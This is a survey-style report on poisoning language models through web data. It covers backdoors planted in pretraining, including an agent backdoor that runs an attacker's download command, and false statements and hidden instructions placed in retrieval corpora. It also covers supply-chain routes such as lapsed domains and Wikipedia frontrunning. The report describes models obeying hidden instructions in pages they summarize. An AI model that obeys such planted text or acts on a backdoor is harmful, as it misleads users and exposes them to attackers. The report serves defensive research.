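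The owner first invents a secret: a prompt of 256 random tokens and a short random response. With a model of their own, they calculate the gradient gₛ, the direction in which the weights would move if the model trained on the secret. They then search for a different text whose gradient gₚ is as similar as possible, which means that it maximizes

cos(gₛ, gₚ) = (gₛ · gₚ) / (|gₛ| |gₚ|).

The value is 1 if the two directions are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. Only the second text goes into the dataset. Training on it moves a model partly in the direction that training on the secret would have.

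The researchers tested this on models with 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters, poisoning less than 0.005% of the tokens. They gave each model the secret prompt and checked whether the tokens of the secret response were among its most likely guesses. For the largest model, the probability of an unpoisoned model matching the response as closely by chance was about 10⁻⁵⁵. The poisoned texts also worked on models of a different size from the one used to create them. Putting the secret directly into the corpus was still more effective.

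To use this method, the owner must know the other developer's tokenizer (the software that cuts text into tokens) and the model's architecture, and must first train a similar model. The resulting texts are strings of unrelated word fragments. Hiding them on a web page would keep readers from noticing them, but a quality classifier can still reject them. A search for known triggers and a filter for nonsense therefore catch different cases. The researchers did not test whether the secret survives the training that turns a model into an assistant.

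### What later training removes

A base model has only learned to predict web text. To make it an assistant, developers fine-tune it on example answers and often train it to prefer the better of two answers. They usually assemble this data privately, so someone who plants text on the web cannot easily influence it. The additional training could weaken or remove a planted behaviour.

Zhang and colleagues put their models through both steps. Besides the claims, they had planted three backdoors, each in separate models. One was meant to make a model write gibberish after a trigger, another to make it repeat its own prompt (which may contain private instructions), and the third to make it answer harmful requests. The gibberish backdoor survived almost intact, with the trigger working on up to 100% of prompts in some models. The repetition backdoor also survived, and in models with more than a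 billion parameters it revealed more of the prompt than a hand-written attack on clean models did.

The backdoor for harmful requests did not measurably survive. The trigger still changed the models' answers, but often made them incoherent. Zhang and colleagues warn that their models may have been too lightly trained to learn such a complex pattern.

The gibberish backdoor also clearly survived when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned. That is a million tokens, more than twice the amount in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. At 0.01%, the backdoor was about as strong as at 0.1%.

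Souly and colleagues report in an appendix that their backdoors from the first stage of training did not survive fine-tuning. This contradicts Hu and colleagues, who cite the study as evidence that such backdoors do survive. Zhang and colleagues wrote their poison as conversations in the formats of several chatbots, which resemble the text used to train a model as an assistant, while Souly and colleagues put theirs into plain documents. This difference may explain the different results, but nobody has tested this directly. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean web text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. The same training quickly stopped the model from reacting to phrases that only resembled the trigger, which would make the backdoor harder to find by accident.

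Fine-tuning weakened the planted preferences in Graf and colleagues' models. In the largest, it reduced the increase from 19.0 points to 2.6, which is hard to distinguish from noise, since a tenth as much planted text gave 3.3. In the smallest, with 65 million parameters, the increase fell only from 18.6 to 7.4. The unlabeled exchanges had no effect on the largest model after fine-tuning (−0.3 points). These results suggest that a few thousand planted comments are unlikely to make an assistant recommend a brand, at least in models this small. Zhang and colleagues, however, found a lasting shift in models of up to 7 billion parameters, and the two studies differ in too many ways to show why their results differ.

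### A backdoor that grows with the model

In October 2026, Hu and colleagues reported a backdoor that survived better in larger models. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb, then turned them into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make them respond to a trigger with a command that downloads and runs a program from an attacker's address. All later training was clean and included the two steps that Zhang and colleagues used, plus reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds.

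With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, the smallest agent issued the command in at least one of 32 attempts for 13.1% of test requests, the middle one for 51.9% and the largest for 92.7%. The chance in a single attempt is lower, and could be as low as 8% for the largest agent. That is still serious, because an agent may meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. On ordinary requests, the agents almost never issued the command, and they did as well on standard tests as agents without the backdoor.

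The trigger in these tests was a file path containing a company's name, of the kind that might appear in a user's own request. An odd string of punctuation, placed in material the agent read, worked for only 10.5% of requests. This result may still be consistent with the advantage of a rare trigger, because a path that looks normal to a person may be rare in web text. Nearly all its occurrences in the corpus would then be planted. Paths that were not in any of the planted documents also triggered the backdoor.

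The form of the documents mattered even more. Invented conversations that demonstrated the behaviour led to the command in 3.2% of requests, compared with 92.7% for ordinary prose that stated the link between trigger and command as a fact. A model can learn a behaviour from text that only describes it. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training teaches an agent how to use its tools without correcting what it has already learned about when to use them. These results are not evidence that a lone hidden instruction would work, since the 0.1% rate corresponds to about 500,000 documents that varied in topic and style.

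The effect nearly disappeared when Hu and colleagues, using the punctuation trigger, cut the poison to 2,500 short documents, about as much text as the 250 longer ones in Souly and colleagues' study. The largest agent then issued the command for 1.4% of requests. With twenty times as many documents, it did so for 0.8%, so chance clearly plays a part, and the researchers trained only one model with each number of documents. Without the trigger, the rate was zero. An amount of text that reliably makes a base model produce gibberish therefore had only a slight effect on an agent with a more complex and harmful backdoor.

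Hu and colleagues expect still larger models to be at least as vulnerable, but the largest they tested has 4 billion parameters. Graf and colleagues saw planted preferences fade as models grew. The two tests measure different things. A preference score is an average over all test items, while checking for at least one success in 32 attempts can detect rare behaviour. Fine-tuning on general conversations may also affect opinions about brands more than it affects an obscure rule about file paths.

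### Evidence from released models

In all these experiments, the researchers planted the text themselves and knew what to look for. The results show what poisoned text can do to a model, but not that text planted on the web has changed any model a company has released. Outsiders would struggle to find a backdoor in a released model without knowing its trigger. A planted preference is easier to observe but hard to trace to its source, since the model may have learned it from genuine reviews or advertising.

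Zhang and colleagues propose that developers put harmless backdoors into their large training runs, at several rates, and check which ones remain in the finished model. The developers would know the triggers and the exact number of planted documents, and could measure the effect of their full training process at a scale no academic group can afford.

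## What hidden text does in a retrieval corpus

A planted passage competes with far less text in retrieval than in training. A training corpus contains billions of documents, while a model that answers from a retrieval corpus typically receives a handful of passages with each question. If one of them contains hidden text, that text makes up a large part of the material the model receives and can change the answer without changing any weights. But the search must first select the passage, and in some realistic tests it rarely does.

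### From page to answer

Suppose a hotel's owner hides the false sentence "The Harbour Hotel is the only hotel in town with a lift" on the hotel's web page, in white letters on a white background. A crawler stores the page, and a text extractor converts it to plain text, dropping the style rule or class name that could have shown the sentence was invisible. The false sentence now appears between two true ones about rooms and breakfast, and all later steps work from this text.

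Software then splits the text into passages. These often overlap, so a sentence cut off at the end of one passage may appear whole in the next. An embedding model converts each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers. When someone asks a question, the system converts the question into a vector too and compares it with the passage vectors, usually by the cosine measure that *Winter Soldier* used for gradients.

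Suppose, as a simplified example, that each vector has only two numbers, the first for how much a text concerns hotels and the second for how much it concerns lifts. The numbers in real vectors have no such labels. The question "Which hotel in town has a lift?" might be (3, 4), the passage with the hidden sentence (4, 3), and a passage about breakfast (5, 0). All three vectors have length 5, so the passage with the hidden sentence scores (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5), or 0.96, and the breakfast passage scores 15/25, or 0.60. A passage that truthfully describes a rival hotel's lift, at (4, 4), would score 0.99.

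The system keeps the k highest-scoring passages, where k is often five. Some systems first pass a longer list to a reranker, a slower model that processes the question together with each passage and re-sorts the list. The software then puts the best passages into the model's input with the question. With k = 2, the model in the example would receive both the honest passage and the false one, with no sign that readers could see only one of them.

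Some systems give the model more than the body of the page. The search agents in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) receive each result's address, title and snippet (the short summary below the title), along with any extracted text. Search engines can take snippets from a page's metadata, so a hidden description could reach the model even if the extractor drops it.

### Three factors

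The chance that hidden text affects the answer to a given question is the product of three probabilities:

P(affected) = P(indexed) × P(retrieved | indexed) × P(believed or obeyed | retrieved).

The last factor covers two harms. A hidden instruction does harm if the model obeys it, and a hidden false statement does harm if the model repeats it to the user as fact. Developers can train a model to ignore commands in retrieved text, but they cannot train it to ignore the statements, because those are the reason for retrieving the text.

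Crawlers and extractors largely determine the first factor. Researchers who study the other two usually put their planted text straight into the corpus, which sets the first factor to 1, and some also guarantee its retrieval. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, for example, assumes that every targeted search returns at least one of the attacker's pages. The success rate in such a test measures only the last factor, so it overstates the risk to an ordinary user.

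### Whether the search selects the text

The chance that a search retrieves planted text can be close to zero. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) added malicious instructions to 11 standard collections for testing search systems and asked natural questions. Unless the planted text was specially prepared, it never appeared among the retrieved passages, because legitimate documents matched the questions better.

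Chang and colleagues then used software to choose a short string of words to put in front of each instruction, so that the instruction's vector moved close to that of one target question. This raised retrieval to nearly 100% across eight embedding models and cost as little as 21 cents per question with OpenAI's models. The attacker has to know roughly what people will ask and be able to query the system's embedding model. If the model is a commercial service, anyone with an account can query it.

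The result for unprepared text may not hold for a hidden line on a real page. Chang and colleagues planted each instruction as a separate item, so it had to match the question on its own. A hidden line in the middle of an article usually ends up in the same passage as the sentences around it. If those sentences answer the question, the system retrieves the whole passage, including the hidden line. Such an instruction needs no preparation, but it can reach only people whose questions the page already answers.

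The ranking method also matters. In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (2026), a language model used as a ranker kept almost all of a set of low-quality adversarial pages out of the results, while keyword search was more vulnerable. But the same ranker let through polished pages written to rank well in search engines. It seems to have rejected poor writing more than false content, so a well-written hidden paragraph would probably pass. Running a language model over every search also often takes too much computation for a large system.

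### False statements that the model repeats

*PoisonedRAG* gave the first clear demonstration that planted falsehoods can determine a retrieval system's answers. Zou, Geng and colleagues released the study in February 2024 and presented it at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2025. They used two collections taken from Wikipedia, with 2.7 million and 5.2 million texts, and one of web documents, with 8.8 million. From each collection, they chose 100 questions with definite answers and assigned each question a wrong answer. For every question, they then added five short texts, in which one part resembled the question and another asserted the wrong answer.

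The system retrieved five passages per question and passed them to PaLM 2, a Google model of the time. PaLM 2 gave the planted answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions in the three collections. Without planted texts, it had answered 70%, 80% and 83% correctly. GPT-4 gave the planted answer at similar rates of 97%, 93% and 92%. These figures count any answer that contains the planted one. When the researchers checked GPT-4's answers for the first collection by hand, they found a rate of 92% rather than 97%.

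Their comparisons on the first collection illustrate the second and third factors. When they planted only copies of the question, the system retrieved them every time but gave the wrong answer to just 3% of questions, because the copies contained no claim to repeat. When they planted only the false statements, the system retrieved about half of them, and 69% of the answers were wrong. The system retrieved nearly three-quarters of the commands to give the wrong answer, but these led to slightly fewer wrong answers (62%).

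The 97% comes from a setup that was unusually favourable to the attack. There were five planted texts, and the model received five passages, of which 4.8 on average were planted. It seldom received a true passage alongside the false ones, and a model that uses only the passages it receives would give the planted answer almost by default.

Later research has weakened that condition. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) presents an attack that plants a single text per question and reportedly outperforms earlier methods. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) tested search agents in small artificial internets. One plausible false page at the top of the results made frontier models much less accurate, even though pages with the right answer were also available. The paper does not claim that a false page lower down would do the same.

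None of these studies hid the planted text. As with training, the results should carry over to hidden statements that get through extraction.

### The same attack in a fuller system

Zou and colleagues' system retrieved whole texts by similarity alone. Many commercial systems also split documents and rerank the results. In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) added both steps and tested the original attack, two newer attacks, and one they designed to survive splitting and reranking. The table shows the share of questions from Zou and colleagues' first collection for which GPT-4o gave the planted answer.

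| Attack | Similarity search only | With splitting and reranking |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 88.2% | 13.3% |
| RAG Paradox | 90.2% | 15.1% |
| Joint-GCG | 94.3% | 32.2% |
| Nie and colleagues' own attack | 92.8% | 92.2% |

Splitting separated the part of a planted text that resembled the question from the part that gave the answer. At the smallest passage size, 128 characters (about 20 words), the best piece of a PoisonedRAG text kept only about a third of the whole text's similarity to the question. The reranker then preferred passages that answered the question directly. *Confundo* (2026) similarly criticizes earlier attacks as effective only on documents too short to need splitting, and reports that slight rephrasing can halve the attacks' success.

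The last row of the table shows that splitting and reranking offer little protection against someone who expects them. Nie and colleagues assume that this person has models similar to those in the target system or can see the reranker's scores. Most site owners who hide text have neither. But a hidden paragraph that states a false answer in plain prose has the main quality that raises a reranker's score, so it needs no special wording to get through splitting and reranking.

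Four published defences reduced the adapted attack's success on the same questions from 92.2% to between 69.0% and 84.1%. These figures may make the defences look better than they are. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) compared answers to the same questions with and without poisoned text, and with and without each defence. Some defences stopped certain attacks but also led the model to give the planted answer where it had not done so without the defence. An overall success rate does not show these new failures because they cancel out some of the prevented ones.

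Dahal and Xiong also separate answers that only mention the planted claim from those that endorse it, and find that the choice of criterion can change which defence ranks best. Nie and colleagues' results seem to combine the two kinds of answer. In the simple system under PoisonedRAG, 88.2% of GPT-4o's responses contained the planted answer and 32.6% contained the correct one. If both figures cover the same questions, at least a fifth of the responses contained both. Some of those may have told the user that the sources disagreed, which is much less harmful than stating the false answer as fact.

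### Hidden instructions in a stored corpus

In *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, Guo and Wei (2026) tested hidden instructions through the whole process, from HTML to answer. They built 6,200 pages in the style of social media, with instructions in five kinds of carrier, including alt text and ARIA attributes, which describe parts of a page to screen readers. Their system split the pages into passages, indexed them, and retrieved five per question. They used four open models, from Mistral-7B to Llama-3-70B, with operator instructions not to follow any commands in the retrieved text.

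The table shows how often the models still obeyed the planted instruction. "HTML cleaning" removes hidden elements and risky attributes before indexing. "All defences" also removes invisible characters and requires every sentence of the answer to cite a passage.

| Carrier | No defence | HTML cleaning | All defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden elements | 34.0% | 12.3% | 5.0% |
| Off-screen text | 30.1% | 9.8% | 4.6% |
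| Alt text | 27.8% | 11.1% | 4.8% |
| ARIA attributes | 9.6% | 9.3% | 5.1% |
| Invisible characters | 23.2% | 23.0% | 4.2% |

These rates count all questions, including those for which the search did not fetch a planted passage. A model can follow only instructions it receives, so the search must have fetched the hidden elements for at least about a third of the questions. Chang and colleagues, by contrast, found that unprepared instructions were never retrieved. The likely reason for the difference is that Guo and Wei put their instructions on pages about the subject of the questions.

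In Guo and Wei's study, tripling the passage length changed the success rate by at most 2.2 percentage points. Splitting text into passages damaged the false claims much more in Nie and colleagues' study, perhaps because some of their passages were far shorter and Guo and Wei's overlapped.

The rates are weak evidence of how often people encounter hidden instructions in practice. Guo and Wei's corpus was full of planted pages, while the rate in Common Crawl was about eight in a million. About half of their pages were variants with the instruction visible, and the results by carrier do not separate these from the hidden ones. Even so, the drop after HTML cleaning shows that much of the effect came through carriers that a program can recognize. Operators have to clean the HTML before extracting the text, because plain text no longer contains the markup that cleaning relies on.

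### Instructions from real pages

Guo and Wei wrote their own instructions, while Khodayari and colleagues tested ones they had found on the web. They removed duplicates, drew 100 instructions at random, and asked 13 models to summarize the page that each came from. Every model received each page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs, and the researchers checked all the summaries by hand.

The plain-text format was the page with its tags stripped. The HTML format kept tags, scripts and comments, and the raw response added the server's headers. The snapshot was a structured description of the page as a browser rendered it. The table's last column is calculated from the other two and excludes failed runs.

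| Format | Obeyed | Failed runs | Obeyed, among completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% | 3.9% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% | 1.4% |
| Snapshot | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| Raw response | 0.2% | 25.8% | 0.3% |

Most runs failed because the page was too long for the model's context window, the most text it can process at once. HTML and raw responses failed far more often because they are much longer than plain text. A failed run produces no summary and is counted as the model not obeying the hidden text, which makes these formats look safer than they are. An operator could not rely on these failures for protection, because a model with a larger window would read the page and might then obey.

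The failures explain only part of the difference. Small models were the most likely to obey, at 8.0% on plain text. Even if all the failed HTML runs had succeeded and the models had obeyed in 8.0% of them, the HTML figure would rise only from 1.1% to about 2.7%, still below the rate for plain text. Khodayari and colleagues attribute the rest to the markup, which lets a model detect that an instruction was in a comment or an invisible element. Another possible reason for snapshots is that a description of the rendered page may leave out some hidden text.

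The 3.9% success rate could underestimate the risk of plain text, because stripping the tags also removes headers and comments. Any instructions placed there would not have reached the model in the plain-text runs, so the success rate among those that did would be higher. This matters for retrieval because most corpora store plain text, although a retrieval system would give the model a few passages from a page rather than the whole page.

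The small models have up to 8 billion parameters, a size an operator might choose to summarize many pages cheaply. The other groups obeyed between 2.4% and 3.4% of the instructions in plain text. Across all formats, the two closed models, ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Mini and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, obeyed in 5 of 800 runs. They pointed out the instruction in a quarter of their runs, compared with about one in twenty for the small models. In six runs, a model warned about the instruction but still followed it, for instance by switching to German.

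OpenAI has released newer models since GPT-5.4, which these rates do not cover. Results for those models would be hard to compare with these unless the tests used similar methods. Khodayari and colleagues used fixed wording from real pages, made one attempt per combination, and counted only whether the model obeyed the instruction in its summary. An attacker can revise the wording until it works. When Guo and Wei tried this on 2,350 pages from real blogs, forums and documentation, the success rate without defences rose from 22.7% to 28.9%. A test that allows many attempts or gives the model tools would also produce different figures.

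### The 280-page study

*Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs* (Verma and Yadav, September 2025) found much higher rates for instructions in non-visible elements. Verma and Yadav made 282 web pages, planted an instruction in half of them, and asked two models for a one-paragraph summary of each page. Llama 4 Scout followed the instruction on 41 of 140 pages (29.3%) and Gemma 9B on 22 (15.7%). In one case, the instruction in a hidden tag was to write like a pirate, and the summary of a page of customer reviews began with "Avast ye, matey!"

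These models received the full HTML, the format in which Khodayari and colleagues measured 1.1%. The difference in instructions probably explains much of the gap. A model can follow an instruction to change the style of a summary and still summarize the page. Following many of the instructions on real pages would mean abandoning the summary to produce random numbers or endless repetition. Verma and Yadav's pages were also made for the test, and each came with a separate copy of its visible text.

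Only four of their eight hiding methods ever worked. Metadata tags accounted for 23 of the 63 successes, comments and transparent text for 19 each, and hidden scripts for 2. Instructions in display:none elements, alt text, screen-reader labels and encoded attributes had no effect. Guo and Wei had considerable success with hidden elements and alt text, but their system had first turned these into ordinary passages. Transparent text may have worked for a similar reason. Browsers treat it as part of the page's text, so the copy of the "visible" text may have included it but left out anything with display:none.

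The total of 63 successes is misleading for a retrieval corpus, because 44 of them used comments, scripts or metadata, which extractors usually drop. The other 19 are the most relevant because they used transparent text, which normally survives extraction.

### Removing a bad passage

An operator can delete a planted passage from the index without retraining the model, but must first trace a wrong answer to the passage that caused it. Keeping a record of which passages the system supplied for each answer helps with this. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) proposes a method for locating the exact characters of poisoned text within a retrieved passage. This precision is useful because hidden text often shares a passage with accurate sentences worth keeping.

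The operator may not find the source by opening the live page, because an index built from an old crawl can keep supplying a sentence that its author has since removed, as happened with many of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found. If the operator deletes the passage from the index but the page stays the same, the next crawl will bring it back unless the operator blocks the page or changes how the extractor handles it.

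Deleting one copy may also leave others in place. Overlapping passages can each contain the same sentence, other sites may have copied the page, and a product that caches answers to common questions may keep serving an old answer. Other operators who crawled the page have their own indexes and won't learn of the problem unless someone tells them.

Deleting the passage does not correct answers that users have already received. Someone may have booked the Harbour Hotel because of its supposed lift, or repeated the claim in a travel blog. A crawler that visits the blog will then collect the claim as ordinary visible text, which checks for hidden elements would not flag.

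## What changes when web data is treated as a supply chain

A supply chain is the series of people and organizations that make the parts of a product and pass them on. In computer security, a supply-chain attack tampers with a part before the victim receives it, so the victim installs the harmful change along with something useful. Text used to train a language model also passes through many people and organizations, most of whom never deal with one another. Treating web data as a supply chain means asking who could have changed a document at each step and who could have noticed.

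### The links between a page and a model

The table lists the usual links. One company may control several of them, for instance when a model developer runs its own crawler.

| Link | Who controls it | Who can alter the data there | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website | The site owner | The owner, staff, and anyone who breaks in | Visitors, if the text is visible |
| Comments, edits and listings | Outside contributors, under the owner's rules | Contributors and moderators | Moderators and readers, if the text is visible |
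| Hosting and domain name | A hosting company and a domain registrar | The host's staff, and whoever registers the name after it lapses | The former owner, who may have lost interest |
| Crawler | Its operator | The operator, and site owners who use cloaking | Someone who compares the crawler's copy with the live page |
| Archive | Its operator, such as Common Crawl | The operator's staff | Users who compare their copies |
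| Dataset publisher | A company or research group | Its staff, through extraction and filtering | Users who trace documents back to the archive |
| Dataset host | The company that stores the files | The publisher, and anyone who takes over its account | Users who check the files they download |
| Model developer | A company or institute | Its staff, when they select, repeat or rewrite text | The developer's own auditors, or outsiders if the corpus is public |
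| Downstream user | A firm or person who uses or adapts the model | The user, who can add training data or retrieved pages | People who recognize a wrong answer |

Hiding text mainly affects the last column. Visitors and moderators are numerous and often know the subject, so they catch much of the bad text they can see. They miss hidden text, and the next people who could catch it handle billions of documents they have not read.

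### Addresses that change hands

Some image datasets are published as lists of web addresses with captions, and anyone who wants the pictures downloads them from the original sites. Maintainers do this because storing hundreds of millions of pictures is expensive and publishing copies can raise copyright and privacy problems. LAION-400M, released in 2021 with 408 million entries, and COYO-700M, released in 2022 with 747 million, both work this way.

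Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, studied what happens when someone else takes over one of these addresses. Site owners lease their domain names, and when a lease lapses, anyone can register the name. The new owner can serve any picture at the old address, while the caption in the list stays the same. The researchers call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer saw one picture and later users receive another.

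"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" reports that in 2022, lapsed domains held 0.71% of the pictures in LAION-400M and 1.51% of those in COYO-700M. Some of these domains were not for sale, but someone who bought the ones with the most pictures per dollar could control 0.01% of either dataset for about $60 a year. That share is roughly 41,000 pictures in LAION-400M or 75,000 in COYO-700M. COYO-700M was vulnerable from the day of its release because some domains had lapsed during the nearly one year its developers spent collecting it.

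Even fewer pictures were enough to affect a model. Carlini and colleagues chose ten pictures and a wrong label for each. For each one, they replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the dataset, in their own copy of LAION-400M. They replaced only pictures with addresses on domains that they could have bought for $1,000 in total. The model they trained gave six of the ten the chosen wrong label. In a second test, nine of ten harmless pictures set off a filter for unsuitable images.

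The attack affects only people who download the dataset after the domain changes hands. To find out whether people were still downloading the datasets, the researchers bought six lapsed domains from each one and recorded the requests. They counted a download only when a single network address requested at least 90% of the pictures the dataset listed on their domains, and found more than 800 in six months. They answered requests for pictures with a "not found" message. Each domain's home page offered to return the name to its former owner, but nobody asked for it.

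The researchers also looked for real attacks by searching for domains whose owner and images had both changed. In a dataset of 3.3 million images, they found one such domain, owned by a speculator who returned an advertisement for every request. They found nothing malicious in a sample of several thousand domains from LAION-400M. The study shows that split-view poisoning was cheap and feasible, but the researchers found no evidence that anyone had done it.

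These results concern images and apply only partly to hidden text. A corpus built from Common Crawl's stored pages avoids the original form of split-view poisoning, because everyone who uses a given crawl receives the same copies. But someone who buys a lapsed domain can still affect the next crawl. Links from other sites make the crawler more likely to visit, and the new owner could keep the old articles while adding text that readers don't see. An operator who builds a retrieval corpus from a list of approved domains faces the same problem. No one appears to have measured how often this happens in either case.

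The term is also used loosely. Bitdefender, a security company, applies it to cloaking, which requires a different check from a change of content after a sale. Comparing an old copy of a page with a new one can reveal such a change, whereas detecting cloaking requires copies that two kinds of visitor received at about the same time.

### Edits timed for a snapshot

Wikipedia publishes regular snapshots of all its articles, twice a month for the English edition. Developers train on these snapshots, since Wikipedia does not allow crawlers to copy its live site. Volunteers undo half of all bad edits within about five minutes, but a snapshot permanently keeps whatever an article contained when it was copied. Because the snapshot software copies articles in a predictable order, Carlini and colleagues could estimate when it would reach each one, usually to within about half an hour. An attacker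 with the same estimate could edit an article just before it is copied, which the researchers call frontrunning.

An edit fails if editors undo it before the copy, or if the attacker makes it too late. The expected share of articles that an attacker could poison is therefore

S = (1/N) Σᵢ (1 − rᵢ)(1 − lᵢ),

where N is the number of articles, rᵢ is the chance that editors undo the edit to article i in time, and lᵢ is 1 if the edit comes too late and 0 otherwise. Editing earlier raises rᵢ, while editing later makes it more likely that lᵢ is 1. With the best compromise between the two, S was 6.5% for English Wikipedia. Across 35 other languages it ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%, mainly because smaller editions have more predictable snapshots.

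Carlini and colleagues calculated these figures from past edits, without changing anything on Wikipedia. They do not expect anyone to reach 6.5%, since Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks accounts that misbehave. However, the estimate assumes only one attempt per article, so someone who repeatedly targeted a few articles could have a higher success rate on those.

An attacker who uses hidden text may not need to time the change. Normally, the attacker has to make a bad edit shortly before the site is copied, so that moderators don't have time to find it. On English Wikipedia, they take 2.5 hours on average. But text that readers can't see, on a site whose owner put it there, can go unnoticed for longer than the month or so between crawls, in which case it doesn't matter when it was added. Khodayari and colleagues' archive search fits this, since about two-thirds of the affected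 pages had already carried an instruction a year earlier, although their sample favoured long-lived ones.

### What the maintainers changed

Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of all ten datasets. By the time the researchers revised their paper for a 2024 conference, six of the datasets came with cryptographic hashes, codes that reveal whether a file has changed. The researchers also gave img2dataset, the program behind about three-quarters of the requests to their domains, an option to check these hashes. The maintainers of LAION-400M left the check optional because it also rejects pictures that have changed for harmless reasons.

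RefinedWeb and two datasets that mix pictures with text came out after the warning without hashes. Researchers at the Wikimedia Foundation acknowledged the frontrunning problem, but Carlini and colleagues report no change to the Wikipedia snapshots.

The conference's reviewers objected that split-view poisoning works only where standard protections are missing, so it reveals no new security flaw. The researchers replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked those protections. Hashes were a familiar remedy, but nobody in the supply chain was responsible for applying them.

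### What the framing adds

Most researchers who study data poisoning assume that an attacker can already change part of the dataset, then study how much damage follows and how to prevent it. Carlini and colleagues cite dozens of papers of this kind. The supply-chain view also covers how the text got into the dataset and how it affects everyone who uses the same source, not just the first model.

Treating web data as a supply chain shows how much trust its users inherit without choosing to. LAION-Aesthetics, a selection of attractive pictures, comes almost entirely from a larger LAION list. Someone who downloads it depends on the owners of thousands of domains, the people who made the larger list and the people who made the selection. Similarly, a developer who trains on FineWeb relies on Common Crawl's copies, on how Trafilatura handles hidden elements, and on filters that cannot detect those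 elements. Each group can easily assume that another has checked the data.

One source can also reach many models. Suppose that ten developers filter the same crawl, and that each pipeline keeps 5.5% of documents with planted text, the rate that Graf and colleagues measured for visible comments after extraction. If all ten use identical filters, each of these documents has a 5.5% chance of reaching every corpus and otherwise reaches none. If the filters work independently, the chance that a document reaches at least one corpus is 1 − (1 − 0.055)¹⁰, or about 43%, though it would rarely reach more than two. The expected number of affected corpora is 0.55 in both cases. Shared tools therefore make failures less frequent, but each failure affects many more models, which an analysis of a single model would miss.

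The same concentration can help defenders. A check in img2dataset protects most people who download these image lists, if they turn it on. Checks for hidden text are best run by someone who still has the HTML, either the archive operator or whoever runs the extractor. A model developer who downloads only the extracted plain text can't practically do this. Treating web data as a supply chain makes it possible to assign the check to a particular link, but doesn't give the people there a reason to take it on.

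Records can also make a recall possible. If a dataset's publisher keeps the address and capture time of every document, and developers record which version they trained on, then someone who discovers a bad site can find the datasets and models that used it. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues traced a FineWeb document back to its Common Crawl record in this way. For most commercial models, outsiders cannot determine whether the model was trained on a given dataset.

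### Where the comparison with software breaks down

The idea of a supply chain came to AI security partly from software. Programmers build on packages of code that other people maintain, and attackers sometimes tamper with a package to reach everyone who installs it. *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain*, published by the security nonprofit OWASP, gives the example of model developers who downloaded a compromised component of PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building models. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre lists training datasets alongside code libraries and plugins as parts of one supply chain.

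A software package normally has a name, a version number and a publisher's account. If its contents change while the version number stays the same, something has gone wrong. A firm can also keep a software bill of materials, which is an inventory of the packages in each of its programs, and search it when it learns of a fault. OWASP recommends extending such inventories to AI.

Web pages rarely have a version number or a signature from their author, and their contents change constantly. When Carlini and colleagues downloaded LAION-400M five months after its release, 175 million of the 408 million images differed measurably from the originals. They found no sign of malice in the domains they examined. A check that flagged every change would therefore be useless for web data.

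Poisoned web data also causes harm differently from malicious software. A malicious package can do damage the first time it runs, and an analyst can show which lines of code are responsible, but a poisoned document may do nothing by itself. Souly and colleagues' backdoor needed more than 100 documents, so no single document was responsible. An inspector could read them all, judge each to be harmless nonsense, and approve it. The effect may also be a matter of degree. Graf and colleagues' models only leaned towards the promoted companies, so no single answer would prove that anything was wrong.

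The comparison fails most clearly on repair. A programmer can replace a bad package with a clean version, but removing a bad document from a training corpus protects only future models, because the current one keeps what it learned. The problem can also spread to models that other people build from it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea et al., 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites research in which backdoors persisted after users trained a model further for their own purposes.

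A retrieval corpus is more like software in that its operator can delete a passage. The comparison with software also suits archives and published datasets, which are fixed files with dates and known publishers. It is weakest for the web pages themselves, where people plant hidden text.

### The joint guidance on AI data security

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and five partner agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and Britain issued the most detailed official advice on the subject. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) treats the data supply chain as one of three main risk areas, along with deliberately altered data and gradual changes in the data a system receives. The advice is mainly for organizations that use AI. *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), an announcement from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, says these include defence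 contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure.

NSA and its partners largely follow Carlini and colleagues in their section on supply chains. They warn about split-view poisoning in curated lists such as LAION's and frontrunning in collections such as Wikipedia's. They repeat the estimate that an attacker could achieve 6.5%, but leave out the warning that blocks and editing limits would probably keep the real figure lower.

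NSA and its partners consider crawled datasets riskier still, because these have no trusted curator to catch bad edits and no original approved version to compare with later copies. They advise developers to rely on agreement between sources, for example by accepting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. They also advise organizations without the resources to check their data properly to avoid crawled datasets until they have some way of establishing trust. Taken literally, this advice would rule out nearly every open corpus for a small developer.

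Agreement between sources is also a weak test for planted text. Khodayari and colleagues found what was probably a single instruction copied onto about a thousand servers. A test that counts websites would accept that instruction and reject accurate information that appears on only one site. A stricter test could require the sources to be independent, but independence is hard to establish for anonymous pages.

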